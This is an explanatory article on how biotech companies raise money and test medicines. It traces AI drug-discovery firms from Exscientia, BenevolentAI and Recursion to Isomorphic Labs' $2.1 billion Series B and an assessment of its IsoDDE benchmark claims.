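# Isomorphic Labs' $2.1 billion Series B and the financing of AI drug discovery in 2026

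## How biotech companies raise money and how medicines are tested

In May 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026), a London subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet that designs drugs with AI, announced that it had raised $2.1 billion from investors. Only one private biotech company had ever raised more in a single round, according to MedCity News' *This TechBio Startup Just Raised $2B Without Disclosing a Single Detail* (2026), and Isomorphic had not named a drug, a disease or a date for a first human trial.

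A biotech that announces a large funding round usually describes at least its leading drug candidate. This makes sense because these companies operate without income and medicines often fail.

### Paying for research without sales

A young biotech has no medicine to sell until a regulator approves one, often ten years or more after the work began. Until then, it pays chemists, laboratories and hospitals out of its cash. The SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, defines burn rate as the speed at which a company spends its cash. Banks seldom lend to a company with no revenue, so a young biotech raises money by selling shares, mostly to venture capital firms, which invest in many young companies and expect a few successes to cover the losses on the rest.

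These sales come in rounds. The first large one is usually the Series A, the next the Series B, and so on. Each should give the company enough cash to reach a result that will persuade the next buyers, such as a promising molecule or data from the first patients. The median biotech venture round in the first half of 2026 was $23.7 million, according to BioCentury's *Biotech drew more venture dollars in 1H26 as deal count stayed lean* (2026). Isomorphic's $2.1 billion was nearly ninety times that. People in the business call a private financing of $100 million or more a megaround. Chambers' *Life Sciences 2026* (2026), a legal guide, cites the investment bank Stifel's count of 80 rounds above that mark in 2025, down from 104 the year before.

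Every round also sets a price for the whole company, called its valuation. Because a private company, unlike a listed one, has no public share price, its valuation is the figure its founders and the incoming investors agree on, as Wallin and Baltaxe explain in *The Interplay of Valuation, Ownership, and Dilution*.

Suppose a company's founders own all 8 million of its shares. They and a venture firm agree that the company is worth $80 million before any new investment (the pre-money valuation), or $10 a share. The firm invests $20 million and receives 2 million new shares. The company is now worth $100 million including the new cash (the post-money valuation), and the firm owns 2 million of its 10 million shares, or 20%. Flow Capital's *Pre-money / Post-money Valuation* warns against the mistake of dividing the $20 million investment by the $80 million pre-money valuation, which gives 25%.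 The founders' stake has fallen from 100% to 80%, which is called dilution, but on paper it is still worth $80 million.

Two years later the company has a promising molecule, and new investors accept a pre-money valuation of $150 million, or $15 a share. They put in $50 million and get a quarter of the company. The founders' share falls to 60% and the first venture firm's to 15%, but both stakes are worth more on paper. The firm paid $20 million for its stake, which is now valued at $30 million.

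The company's $200 million valuation is four times the $50 million that investors paid for a quarter of its shares, and nobody has paid that price for the whole company. The investors' shares probably also carry better terms than the founders'. Venture firms tend to buy preferred stock, and if someone buys the company, holders of common stock typically get paid last, after lenders and preferred holders, according to the SEC. So a valuation is decent evidence of what a few buyers would risk on one kind of share, but weaker evidence of what the whole company would sell for.

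In some rounds, investors commit to a total but pay it in tranches, with part at signing and the rest when the company reaches a milestone, such as permission to begin a trial. In *Record $85.7 Billion Invested; Up Rounds Remain Strong* (2026), a report on venture deals in the second quarter of 2026, the law firm Cooley found that 29.6% of life sciences rounds had this structure. Its third-quarter figure was 31.7%, but that is only 13 of 41 deals, so the rise may well be noise.

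Large drug companies are another source of cash, and a research deal with one need not require the founders to give up any shares. The large company pays the biotech to find molecules for diseases it cares about. Part of the money comes upfront, and the biotech keeps it whatever happens. The rest is milestone payments, which are due only if the work succeeds. Eli Lilly paid Isomorphic $45 million upfront in a January 2024 deal and promised up to $1.7 billion more, while Novartis paid $37.5 million upfront and promised up to $1.2 billion more, according to BioSpace's *AI-Fueled Isomorphic Bags $2.1B, the Second Largest Biotech Round Ever*. Only about 3% of each deal's combined total, the figure headlines often use, was guaranteed.

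Large pharmaceutical companies need such outside work. Between 2015 and 2021, they got 65% of their newly approved drugs from elsewhere, mostly from biotech firms, according to *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025).

Venture funds eventually want their money back. They can get it when another company buys the biotech or when the biotech lists its shares on a stock market, where it can also raise more from the public. Listings were scarce in 2025, and Orrick's *A Quarterly Report on Financing Trends* (2026) describes sale to another company as the main way for investors to cash out. Stifel's analysts, cited by Chambers, expected 2026 listings to favor companies with strong proof-of-concept data, meaning early evidence that a drug works. An ordinary biotech's next round of funding therefore depends a good deal on its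 next trial result.

### From target to approval

Work on a medicine usually begins with a target, which is a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that researchers think drives a disease. They choose it before they know whether acting on it will help patients. Statins, for instance, block an enzyme that the body uses to make cholesterol, and this did turn out to reduce the risk of heart attacks.

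Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target. The molecule has to bind tightly to it (have high binding affinity) without affecting similar proteins. It also has to reach the right tissue and last long enough to work, without being toxic. Improving one of these properties often worsens another, so the search can take years.

Preclinical tests in cells and animals come next. If the candidate looks safe enough, the company files a trial application, called an IND in the United States and a CTA in Britain and the EU. A regulator must clear the application before anyone takes the drug.

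Phase 1 trials generally give rising doses to a small number of healthy volunteers, mainly to test safety, as *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* describes. Phase 2 trials enroll patients with the disease to find the right dose and look for a first sign of benefit. Phase 3 trials test for that benefit in larger groups. The company then submits its results to the regulator, which decides whether to approve the medicine.

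The table gives averages for each stage. Most of them come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024), which combined trial contracts with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records for 2000 to 2018. The success rates from Phase 1 onward are newer and come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024). Chancellor calculated them for the data company Citeline from 10,954 programs between 2014 and 2023, each program being one drug for one disease.

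| Stage | People per trial | Length in months | Cost for one drug (2018 dollars) | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | none | 31 | $11.8 million | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 51 | 28 | $7.1 million | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | 235 | 34 | $21.0 million | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 630 | 38 | $89.3 million | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | none | 16 | $2.6 million | 91.8% |

The stages overlap, so adding up their months would overstate the total. Counted from the start of one stage to the start of the next, Sertkaya and colleagues' figures give a little under ten years from preclinical work to approval, including about seven for human trials and review. Newer estimates are longer. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median for clinical development alone at 10 years in 2025, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the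 gaps between trials had grown by three months.

The cost of developing a drug is harder to pin down. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that a drug that succeeds at every stage costs $172.7 million, including studies after approval. They also account for the cost of failed drugs. They assume that only about one in eight drugs that enter Phase 1 reaches the market, so a $7.1 million Phase 1 works out to roughly $57 million per approved drug. Including failures at every stage raises the total to $515.8 million, and adding 11% a year for the money tied up during development raises it to $879.3 million.

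Of all the stages of drug development, preclinical research has the share of total cost that changes most depending on which costs are included. It accounts for 6.8% of the cost of a single successful drug. The share rises to 27% when failures are included, because companies pay for preclinical work on many drugs for each one that succeeds. It reaches 40.2% with the cost of capital, because companies wait longest for a return on this stage. This is a good reason to improve early research, with or without AI.

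Deloitte's *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* instead starts with what the 20 largest drug companies spend on research and development, including failures, and compares that with the drugs they have in late-stage development. The result for 2025 is $2.67 billion per drug. Isomorphic's $2.1 billion would pay for about four approved drugs at $515.8 million each, but less than one at Deloitte's figure.

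### Why about one drug in ten gets through

Start with 1,000 drugs entering Phase 1 and apply the success rates in the table. Of these, 473 go on to Phase 2, 132 reach Phase 3, 73 go to the regulator and 67 win approval:

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067

That is 6.7%, or one in fifteen. The familiar "one in ten" comes from a 2014 study of 835 companies. Schuhmacher and colleagues list that study's rates as 64%, 32%, 60% and 83%. These rounded figures multiply to about 10.2%, close to the published 10.4%.

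Phase 1 success fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this to companies looking for hints of benefit already in Phase 1 and giving up on weak candidates sooner, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that drugs got worse. But this can't fully explain the fall, because dropping weak candidates early should raise success rates in later phases, and those fell too.

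The success rate also depends on how successes are counted. Schuhmacher and colleagues calculated a 14.3% success rate for 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022 by comparing the number of drugs that entered trials with the number that won a first approval. If a company tries one drug in five diseases and wins approval in one, their method counts one success, while Chancellor's counts one success and four failures. One in ten is a fair middle figure, but anyone claiming that a company beats the average should specify which one they are using.

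The relevant average also depends on the disease. In Chancellor's data, the chance that a drug entering Phase 1 is eventually approved is 19.1% for blood diseases, 9.3% for autoimmune and immune disorders, and 4.7% for cancer. Isomorphic's programs are in cancer and immunology, according to BioSpace.

Most of the loss happens in Phase 2. If every drug passed Phase 1 and the other rates stayed the same, the overall chance of success would rise from 6.7% to 14%. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate instead would raise it to 13%. The 14% is probably too high, since some of the drugs that now fail in Phase 1 would fail later.

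### Where AI comes in

Drug developers mostly use AI to design the molecule. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes the AI-enabled programs that smaller biotech companies have brought into trials. In the largest group of programs, companies used AI to design a drug candidate, typically against a known target. In a smaller group, they used it to find the target, and in a handful they did both. In some programs, they used it to choose the disease or the patients.

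Designing a molecule is a different problem from choosing its target. A model may correctly predict that a molecule will bind tightly to a protein, but the drug won't help patients if the protein has nothing to do with the disease, or if its level rises because of the disease rather than causing it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, says that Phase 1 trials mainly test the molecule, while Phase 2 trials test whether acting on the target treats the disease. This fits the early record of AI-discovered drugs, which have done better than average in Phase 1 and about average in Phase 2.

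Lack of benefit is also the most common reason drugs fail. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* attributes about half of failures to it and a quarter to safety. The target isn't always wrong when a drug doesn't work, because a company can also pick the wrong dose or the wrong patients. Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributes. One critic pointed to such decisions and to poorly tested targets. *Six decades of evidence*, a 2026 reply to that critic, argues that the data cannot rule out another cause, the differences between laboratory animals and people.

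Human genetics is the one fairly good guide to targets. If people born with a weak version of a protein are less likely to get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein is more likely to help. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimates that drugs with this general kind of genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without. The estimate was hard to check because it relied on proprietary data, but *ct-validation* replicated it with open software in October 2026.

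Better design can still help with targets indirectly. When a mediocre molecule fails in Phase 2, nobody can be sure whether the molecule or the target was at fault, so a better molecule makes for a fairer test of the target. Some proteins with good evidence behind them also have no drug because chemists have found nowhere for a molecule to attach. If AI could make it possible to drug even a few of these, companies could choose targets for their biology and worry less about the chemistry. MedCity News reports that Novartis began its work with Isomorphic on three targets it considered particularly challenging, though the companies have not disclosed which ones.

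## 2012 to 2024: the first AI drug companies and what investors learned from them

Some of the first companies to raise large sums for AI drug discovery focused on designing molecules, and others on choosing which targets those molecules should act on. Exscientia, spun out of the University of Dundee in 2012, worked mainly on molecules. Its models proposed compounds, chemists made and tested a small number of them, and the results went back into the models for another round. BenevolentAI, which started in London in 2013, worked mainly on targets. Its software searched scientific papers and databases for links between proteins and diseases that researchers had missed. Recursion, a Salt Lake City company founded in November 2013, ran its own experiments on a huge scale. It switched off genes in human cells or exposed the cells to chemicals, photographed them, and trained models to recognize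 which compounds made diseased cells look healthy again.

All three were platform companies, meaning that investors valued them for a method that could yield many drugs. If a method improves the odds of success for every drug a company tries, the company is worth more than the few drugs it has today. But nobody can check those odds until several drugs have gone through Phase 2, so until then the company's valuation depends on investors' trust in the method.

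An AI drug company's valuation could change a lot without any trial results. BenevolentAI raised $115 million in 2018 at a pre-money valuation of $2 billion, according to Citeline's *BenevolentAI Scoops $115M For AI Drug Development*. In September 2019 Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, invested $90 million, and Endpoints News' *BenevolentAI draws $90M from Temasek amid reports of halved valuation* described leaks that the new valuation was half the old one. The fund manager Neil Woodford, one of BenevolentAI's backers, was reportedly preparing to sell his stake to raise cash for a fund he had frozen, and his hurry to sell may have had more to do with the cut than the science did.

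### The boom of 2020 and 2021

Then investors put large sums into all of biotech. The figures below come from J.P. Morgan's *Q4 2025 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2025), which uses data from DealForma. The venture totals are sums of the report's quarterly figures, and the 2025 figures run through December 15.

| Year | Venture money | Venture rounds | US stock market listings | Raised in listings |
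|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $32.4 billion | 661 | 77 | $14.7 billion |
| 2021 | $44.3 billion | 774 | 100 | $15.7 billion |
| 2022 | $27.7 billion | 551 | 17 | $2.5 billion |
| 2023 | $22.1 billion | 460 | 13 | $2.7 billion |
| 2024 | $27.8 billion | 461 | 19 | $3.8 billion |
| 2025 | $24.6 billion | 413 | 9 | $1.6 billion |

J.P. Morgan's *2024 Biopharma Industry Insights* (2025), which also uses DealForma data, gives a 2019 total of $18.8 billion, less than half the 2021 total. By 2023 venture funding had fallen by half. Stock market listings fell faster and further, from 100 in 2021 to 17 the next year.

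Interest rates are probably a large part of the explanation. They were near zero during the boom, and the US Federal Reserve raised them above 5% between early 2022 and mid-2023. Higher rates hurt biotech more than most industries because its income is further in the future. A drug that will bring in $1 billion ten years from now is worth about $463 million today to an investor who wants an 8% annual return, but only about $322 million, or 30% less, to one who wants 12%.

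### Recursion and Exscientia

Recursion listed in April 2021, near the top of the market, having already raised $448.9 million from private investors. Recursion (2021) announced that the listing raised another $501.8 million before fees, at $18 a share. BioWorld (2021) ranked it as the second-largest biopharma listing of the year so far and the eighth-largest ever, even before the banks exercised their option to buy extra shares. The shares closed their first day at $31.30, valuing the company at more than $5 billion, according to Bloomberg News' *Recursion Pharmaceuticals Jumps in Debut After $436 Million IPO* (2021).

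Exscientia followed that October. Exscientia (2021) reported raising $510.4 million, with $350.4 million from the listing and $160 million from a simultaneous private sale of shares to the Gates Foundation and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. The listing price of $22 a share valued the company at $2.9 billion, according to Global Venturing. *AI specialist Exscientia raises $510m in upsized IPO, placing*, in the trade outlet pharmaphorum, called the company's technology "still largely unproven".

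Recursion repeatedly sold shares to raise cash, and each time the price fell or stayed about the same. It sold shares at $9.80 in October 2022, at $6.49 to the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2023, and at $6.50 in June 2024. These sales diluted existing shareholders without the rising valuation that normally makes up for dilution. The June 2024 sale raised $230 million before costs and required 35.4 million new shares, compared with 12.8 million at the listing price.

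Recursion lost $239.5 million in 2022, $328.1 million in 2023 and $463.7 million in 2024. By the end of 2024 it had no approved drug, and its losses since its founding came to $1.4 billion, almost exactly what it had raised by selling shares for cash. That year it spent $142.6 million on its platform, more than three times as much as in 2022, and $62.9 million on clinical development.

Exscientia stopped an early trial of a cancer drug, EXS21546, after concluding that the drug was not promising enough. In February 2024 its board fired Andrew Hopkins, the founder and chief executive, over relationships with two employees that it judged inappropriate. The shares fell as much as 20% that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exscientia Fires CEO for Alleged Inappropriate Relationships* (2024).

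In August 2024 Recursion and Exscientia agreed to merge. Recursion (2024) announced that Exscientia's shareholders would get 0.7729 of a Recursion share for each of theirs and would own about 26% of the combined company. At Recursion's June price of $6.50, those terms valued an Exscientia share, which had once sold for $22, at about $5. BioSpace reported that both companies' shares had fallen around 80% since listing. For Recursion, that is right if measured from the first day's close, but people who bought at $18 had lost 64%.

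GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, cited a Reuters estimate that the deal valued Exscientia at $688 million. The two companies together held about $850 million in cash, of which Recursion had $474 million, so Exscientia must have held roughly $376 million. Excluding that cash, Recursion paid only a little over $300 million, in its own shares, for all of Exscientia's technology, drugs and partnerships.

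### BenevolentAI

BenevolentAI went public through a merger with Odyssey, agreed in December 2021. Odyssey was a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell that raises money on the stock market and then looks for a private company to merge with. It had €300 million, and other investors promised €135 million more. The deal valued BenevolentAI at €1.1 billion before the new money and €1.5 billion after it.

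BenevolentAI went public in April 2022 by merging with a SPAC, whose shareholders can ask for their money back if they don't want to own the company it has found. They handed back about 25 million shares. City AM's *Biotech BenevolentAI to make £1.3bn market debut in Europe’s biggest Spac deal* had reported that BenevolentAI would raise €390 million, but when trading began, BenevolentAI (2022) reported €225 million. SPAC shareholders were cashing out of most deals by that spring, so this probably wasn't a judgment on AI in particular, though it left the company with much less time before it would need more money.

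BenevolentAI told its new shareholders that its drugs would be more likely to succeed in clinical trials than those developed by traditional methods. A year later, its lead drug, an eczema cream, failed a Phase 2 trial in 91 adults. Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI, cruel R&D* (2023) reported that the cream was safe but worked no better than a placebo. The company had planned to license the drug to a larger company that year.

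In May 2023 BenevolentAI dropped the drug and said it would lay off up to 180 of its 363 permanent staff. Its shares had fallen 79% in a year, according to Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI makes deep cuts after midphase flop*. In 2024 the co-founder Ken Mulvany, who still owned 23% of the company, won back a seat on the board after challenging the company over its costs, strategy and governance. pharmaphorum's *Shakeup at BenevolentAI continues with job, programme cuts* put the company's value at around £85 million, down from more than £1 billion at listing.

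That December, BenevolentAI (2024) published Mulvany's plan to sell software tools to other drug companies and hand early drugs to partners sooner. The company had £38.1 million in cash at the middle of the year, according to MedCity News, and its board thought a stock market listing was no longer worth the cost. It left the exchange by merging with a shell company, much as it had joined. BenevolentAI's *Result of Extraordinary General Meeting and Delisting from Euronext Amsterdam* (2025) dates the merger to March 12, 2025.

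### From platforms to drugs in trials

Investors came to prefer companies with a drug in trials over companies with only a method. Ben Zercher, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told BioSpace in May 2026 that AI drug developers had been pushed for two years from "platform promises" toward "clinical specificity".

Funding round sizes support his view. In 2021 the median round for a platform company was $46 million, close to the $47 million for a company with a drug in Phase 2, according to J.P. Morgan. By 2024 the platform median had fallen to $28 million, while the Phase 2 median was $50 million and the Phase 3 median $98 million. These figures cover all platform companies, not only those using AI, so they show a change in investors' preferences across biotech that also affected AI companies.

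In 2022 the median round shrank for preclinical companies and at every clinical stage, but platform companies still raised a median of $46 million. Their median didn't fall until 2023, when it dropped to $32 million. Investors may have waited another year for results before cutting back, or the larger platform rounds of 2022 may have been in negotiation before the slump.

Companies changed their pitch to match. When Recursion and Exscientia announced their merger, one of their main selling points was that they expected about ten trial results within 18 months. They also cited more than $20 billion in possible payments from partners, but expected only about $200 million of that in the next two years.

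### AI, targets or the market?

Preferring drugs already in trials makes sense for an investor who can't wait ten years. The three companies lost their value for different reasons, and those reasons determine whether the preference is also a sensible conclusion about AI.

Recursion's fall had little to do with failed drugs. Its first Phase 2 result came in September 2024, after it had already sold shares at $6.50 and agreed to the merger. Nobody yet knew whether its targets were good or its models useful. The collapse in the market for biotech shares explains much of the fall, but not all of it, because venture funding rose by about a quarter in 2024 and Recursion's share price in June was no higher than the year before. The obvious other candidate is spending, since the company's annual loss had nearly doubled in two years and shareholders could expect to be diluted again.

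BenevolentAI is the best case for blaming the science. Its software identified a family of proteins called Trk receptors as a cause of itch and inflammation in eczema. The company's drug, a cream, blocked them, but patients got no better. The target was probably wrong, which would also be a failure of the AI, because the AI picked it. But the cream may instead have failed because too little of it got through the skin.

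But people had tried the same approach without AI. Creabilis had tested a drug against one of these receptors in eczema more than a decade earlier, as Fierce Biotech pointed out. That is awkward for a company selling insights that humans had missed, but it also makes the failure poor evidence that software picks worse targets than people do. BenevolentAI did have one real success. Early in the pandemic it proposed baricitinib, an existing Eli Lilly arthritis drug, for Covid-19, and the FDA later approved that use. Lilly owned the drug, so it received the sales revenue.

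One failed trial is weak evidence in any case. An ordinary drug fails in Phase 2 about 72% of the time. Suppose BenevolentAI's method really did double the odds of success, from 28% to 56%. Its drug would still fail 44% of the time. An investor who started out thinking it equally likely that the method doubled the odds or did nothing should, after one failure, have put the chance that it worked at 38%:

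0.44 ÷ (0.44 + 0.72) ≈ 0.38

That is a drop in confidence, but a much smaller one than the fall in the shares. The shares fell further because BenevolentAI needed a deal for this drug to help pay for the next ones. A platform company is supposed to survive a failed drug, but one with £38 million in the bank can't survive many. The cash it has left at its first failure may matter more than the quality of its models.

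Exscientia's case is the least clear because, within about three years of listing, the company had a disappointing drug, fired its founder and faced a bad market. Outsiders probably can't separate the effects of these events.

None of the three had time to find out whether its method worked, because a drug takes about ten years to reach approval and these companies went public in 2021 and 2022 with young pipelines. By 2024 their shareholders had learned that platforms are expensive to run and slow to prove, but not much about whether the AI worked.

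### Xaira's billion dollars

Xaira Therapeutics launched in San Francisco in April 2024 with more than $1 billion and no drug in trials, at a time when the median platform round was $28 million. Altos Labs, another platform company, had launched with $3 billion in 2022, but Xaira raised its money after the slump, which was supposed to have made investors more cautious.

Xaira had people and models but no drug pipeline. Its co-founder David Baker, of the University of Washington, had built some of the best-known software for designing new proteins, and researchers who worked on it joined the company. Its chief executive, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, had been chief scientific officer of the biotech company Genentech. BioSpace reported in *AI-Powered Xaira Launches with $1B, Ex-Genentech Execs Look to Transform R&D* that Xaira also absorbed technology and staff from the gene-sequencing company Illumina,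 and the protein-analysis group of Interline, a biotech that had launched with $92 million in 2021.

The venture firm ARCH called Xaira its largest initial funding commitment ever, in a statement carried by TMCnet (2024). The investors argued that the technology had changed, and that a company starting in 2024 could build on more data and quickly improving models. This is a fair reply to critics who cite BenevolentAI, whose eczema drug came from much older software.

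However, the billion dollars is weaker evidence of outside demand than it looks. ARCH had co-founded Xaira with Foresite Labs, an incubator tied to the investment firm Foresite Capital, so ARCH was investing in a company it had helped create. Xaira also described the sum as "committed capital", which means that investors had promised the money but had not necessarily paid it.

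## 2021 to February 2026: how Isomorphic Labs reached its second funding round

Like Xaira, Isomorphic Labs began with celebrated protein-modeling software and a wealthy backer that had helped create the company. Its backer was Alphabet, which already owned the AI laboratory DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, founded Isomorphic in February 2021 and runs both. Isomorphic's goal was to turn AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, into a business, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026).

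### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what can attach to it. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind made freely available in 2021, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, and for many single proteins it is nearly as accurate as an experiment. More than 3 million researchers have used the free database of its predictions, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026).

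AlphaFold 2 is only a start for a drug designer, because it gives the shape of a protein with no drug attached. A chemist also wants to know where a candidate molecule would sit and whether the protein would bend to fit around it. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic released in May 2024, predicts how proteins and other biological molecules interact (Fortune, 2024). The user enters a protein together with a drug, a piece of DNA or another protein, and gets back a position for every atom in the combined structure.

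AlphaFold 3 first estimates how each part of the molecules relates to every other part. It then starts from a random cloud of atoms and refines it, step by step, into a structure. Different random starts, called seeds, can lead to different structures, so the model also scores each one, and the user normally takes the highest-scoring one.

Neither AlphaFold 2 nor AlphaFold 3 predicts how tightly a drug binds to its target. AlphaFold 3 might place a strong drug and a useless one in the same pocket in much the same way. In June 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-2, an open-source model in the style of AlphaFold 3 that also predicts binding affinity. By then an outside group could build a fair imitation of AlphaFold 3, which was a problem for Isomorphic because its main asset was its technical lead.

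### Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson

Isomorphic's first income came from drug companies. In their January 2024 deals with it, Eli Lilly and Novartis guaranteed $82.5 million in total and promised up to $2.9 billion more if the work succeeded.

Average success rates give a rough value for those later payments. About 68% of drugs get through preclinical testing and 6.7% of those that enter trials win approval, so a drug at the start of preclinical testing has about a 4.6% chance of approval. If every payment depended on approval, Isomorphic could expect around $130 million. An investor who wants 12% a year would value that at a little over $40 million today if it arrived in ten years. Real contracts pay some milestones before approval, which raises their value, but usually reserve others for drugs that sell well, which lowers it. The estimate also starts at preclinical testing, and Isomorphic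 still had to find molecules to test.

These deals are weak evidence that Lilly and Novartis were convinced the method works. The $45 million Lilly paid upfront is less than 2% of the $2.67 billion that Deloitte estimates a large company spends for each drug, so a drug company can afford to try a method it thinks will probably fail.

Novartis widened the collaboration just over a year after it began, according to Isomorphic Labs (2025). This is better evidence because Novartis's chemists had by then seen how Isomorphic's predictions compared with their own experiments, information outsiders didn't have. An extension can be cheap too, so this doesn't prove much, but it is probably the most informative thing any partner did before 2026.

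Johnson & Johnson had also signed a deal by February 2026. The three partnerships could together be worth billions of pounds, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. The article gave no separate figure for the Johnson & Johnson deal.

### Losses, and the first $600 million from outside

Isomorphic's spending grew quickly even before it had partners. Sifted, a news outlet that covers European startups, took these figures from the company's accounts:

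| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | £12 million | £49 million |
| Staff costs | £7 million | £20 million |
| Employees | 43 | 71 |
| Loss after tax | £17 million | £60 million |

The company had no turnover in 2023 and only $583,000 in operating income from its two new partnerships. It had no outside investors, so Alphabet must have covered nearly all of the £77 million it lost over the two years. The 2023 loss was about $75 million at that year's exchange rate, so the upfront payments from Lilly and Novartis would have covered about 13 months of losses at the 2023 pace.

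In March 2025 Isomorphic raised $600 million in its first round from outside investors, led by the New York venture firm Thrive Capital, as Fortune (2025) reported. Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, said the company had "earned a rare position to define a new age of drug discovery". By then Isomorphic was working on its own drugs as well as drugs for its partners.

This round was better evidence of outside demand than Xaira's $1 billion, because Thrive had not helped create the company it was backing. Isomorphic had no trial results yet, so Thrive was investing in its team, its method and its head start.

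The $600 million would have covered eight years of losses at the 2023 rate, but by February 2026 Isomorphic had more than 300 employees, according to Endpoints News, over four times as many as in 2023. If losses grew in line with staff, they would have passed $300 million a year, and $600 million would last about two years. This estimate is rough, since computing and laboratory costs don't have to follow headcount, but it suggests a second round in 2026 was roughly on schedule.

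### What IsoDDE predicts

On February 10, 2026, three months before the second round, Isomorphic announced the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), the private set of AI models its drug designers use. It published the results in a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026). IsoDDE predicts the structure of a protein with a drug or an antibody attached, how tightly a drug binds, and where on a protein a drug could attach.

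The table gives the main results. The IsoDDE scores are the company's own, as reported in the trade article *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. Boltz-2's affinity scores were published by its developers and are listed in *Ruby* (2026), from Isomorphic's competitor Genesis Molecular AI. *Ruby* also repeats IsoDDE's three affinity scores from the technical report, and they match those in the trade article.

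| Task | Benchmark | IsoDDE | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a drug in an unfamiliar protein | Runs N' Poses, hardest group | 50% correct | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Place a drug in a protein | FoldBench | 75.99% correct | AlphaFold 3: 64.90% |
| Place an antibody on its target | FoldBench | 75.58% correct | AlphaFold 3: 47.90% |
| Place an antibody very accurately | 334 new complexes | 39% correct | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
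| Predict binding affinity | FEP+ 4 | 0.85 correlation | Physics (FEP+): 0.78; Boltz-2: 0.66 |
| Predict binding affinity | OpenFE | 0.73 correlation | Physics (FEP+): 0.72; Boltz-2: 0.62 |
| Predict binding affinity | CASP16 | 0.75 correlation | Boltz-2: 0.65 |
| Find pockets | Proteins newer than the training data | 0.75 precision-recall | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Find hidden pockets | The hidden pockets in that set | 0.17 precision-recall | P2Rank: 0.10 |

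Researchers usually count a drug's predicted position in a protein as correct if the drug's atoms are, on average, within about 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of where an experiment finds them. Runs N' Poses sorts its test cases by how closely they resemble structures that models such as AlphaFold 3 trained on, and the 50% figure is for the least similar group.

This group matters most because models like AlphaFold 3 seem to rely heavily on memorized examples. In one experiment, researchers altered proteins to fill in the binding site so that no drug could fit, and the models still confidently placed the drug there. A model that has only memorized where drugs usually go is little help with proteins nobody has drugged before, where a better design tool would be most valuable. IsoDDE still gets half of the hardest group wrong, and its gain over AlphaFold 3 was much smaller on FoldBench,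 a broader test, than on that group.

An antibody is a large protein that binds to its target with several loops. DockQ scores predictions of this binding from 0 to 1, based on how well the predicted contact between the two proteins matches the real one. A score above 0.23 usually counts as acceptable, but Isomorphic's figure of 39% uses a much stricter cutoff of 0.8. Its claim to be 19.8 times as good as Boltz-2 depends on that cutoff, because Boltz-2 almost never reaches it. Its claim to be 2.3 times as good as AlphaFold 3 is more informative.

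IsoDDE also placed the most variable loop of the antibody within 2 ångströms in 70% of cases, compared with 58% for AlphaFold 3. Using more computing, with 1,000 seeds for each case, raised the share of very accurate predictions from 39% to 59%.

**Binding affinity.** Suppose a chemist has a promising molecule and 50 ideas for changing it. Making and testing all 50 would take months, so it helps to predict which few will bind most tightly. The standard physics-based method, free energy perturbation (FEP), starts from a structure of the protein with one of the molecules attached. Software simulates the movement of the atoms while gradually turning that molecule into a slightly different one, then repeats this with the molecule in water. The difference between the energy changes in the two simulations indicates which molecule binds better. One prediction can take many hours on a graphics processor,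 and experts have to set it up.

The benchmarks compare such predictions with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the predictions track the measurements perfectly, and 0 means they don't track them at all. Researchers calculate the correlation within each series of related molecules and then average the results, so a model can be badly wrong about how tightly a whole series binds and still score well if it gets the differences between the molecules right. This is a reasonable way to score a tool for choosing among 50 ideas.

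The evidence for Isomorphic's headline claim, that IsoDDE can beat physics-based methods, is thin. The 0.85 comes from FEP+ 4, which contains only 87 measurements on four proteins, all from the kinase family, which chemists have studied heavily. In *STORM*, Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026) calculated standard errors of 0.05 to 0.06 for the two main models they tested on it. The error should be smaller for a score as high as 0.85, but a lead of 0.07 is still weak evidence. OpenFE has ten times as many measurements, 873 on 39 proteins, and IsoDDE's lead there was 0.01, well within the noise.

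It is fairer to say that IsoDDE roughly ties with the physics-based method. That would still be very useful, because IsoDDE is far faster and doesn't need a measured structure. A chemist could use it to rank thousands of candidate molecules, including ones for proteins whose structures nobody has measured.

The third affinity test, CASP16, was a blind contest whose organizers kept the measurements secret until the entries were in. They released the measurements in late 2024, so a system announced in 2026 was almost certainly tested after they became public. The test also covers only 140 measurements on two proteins.

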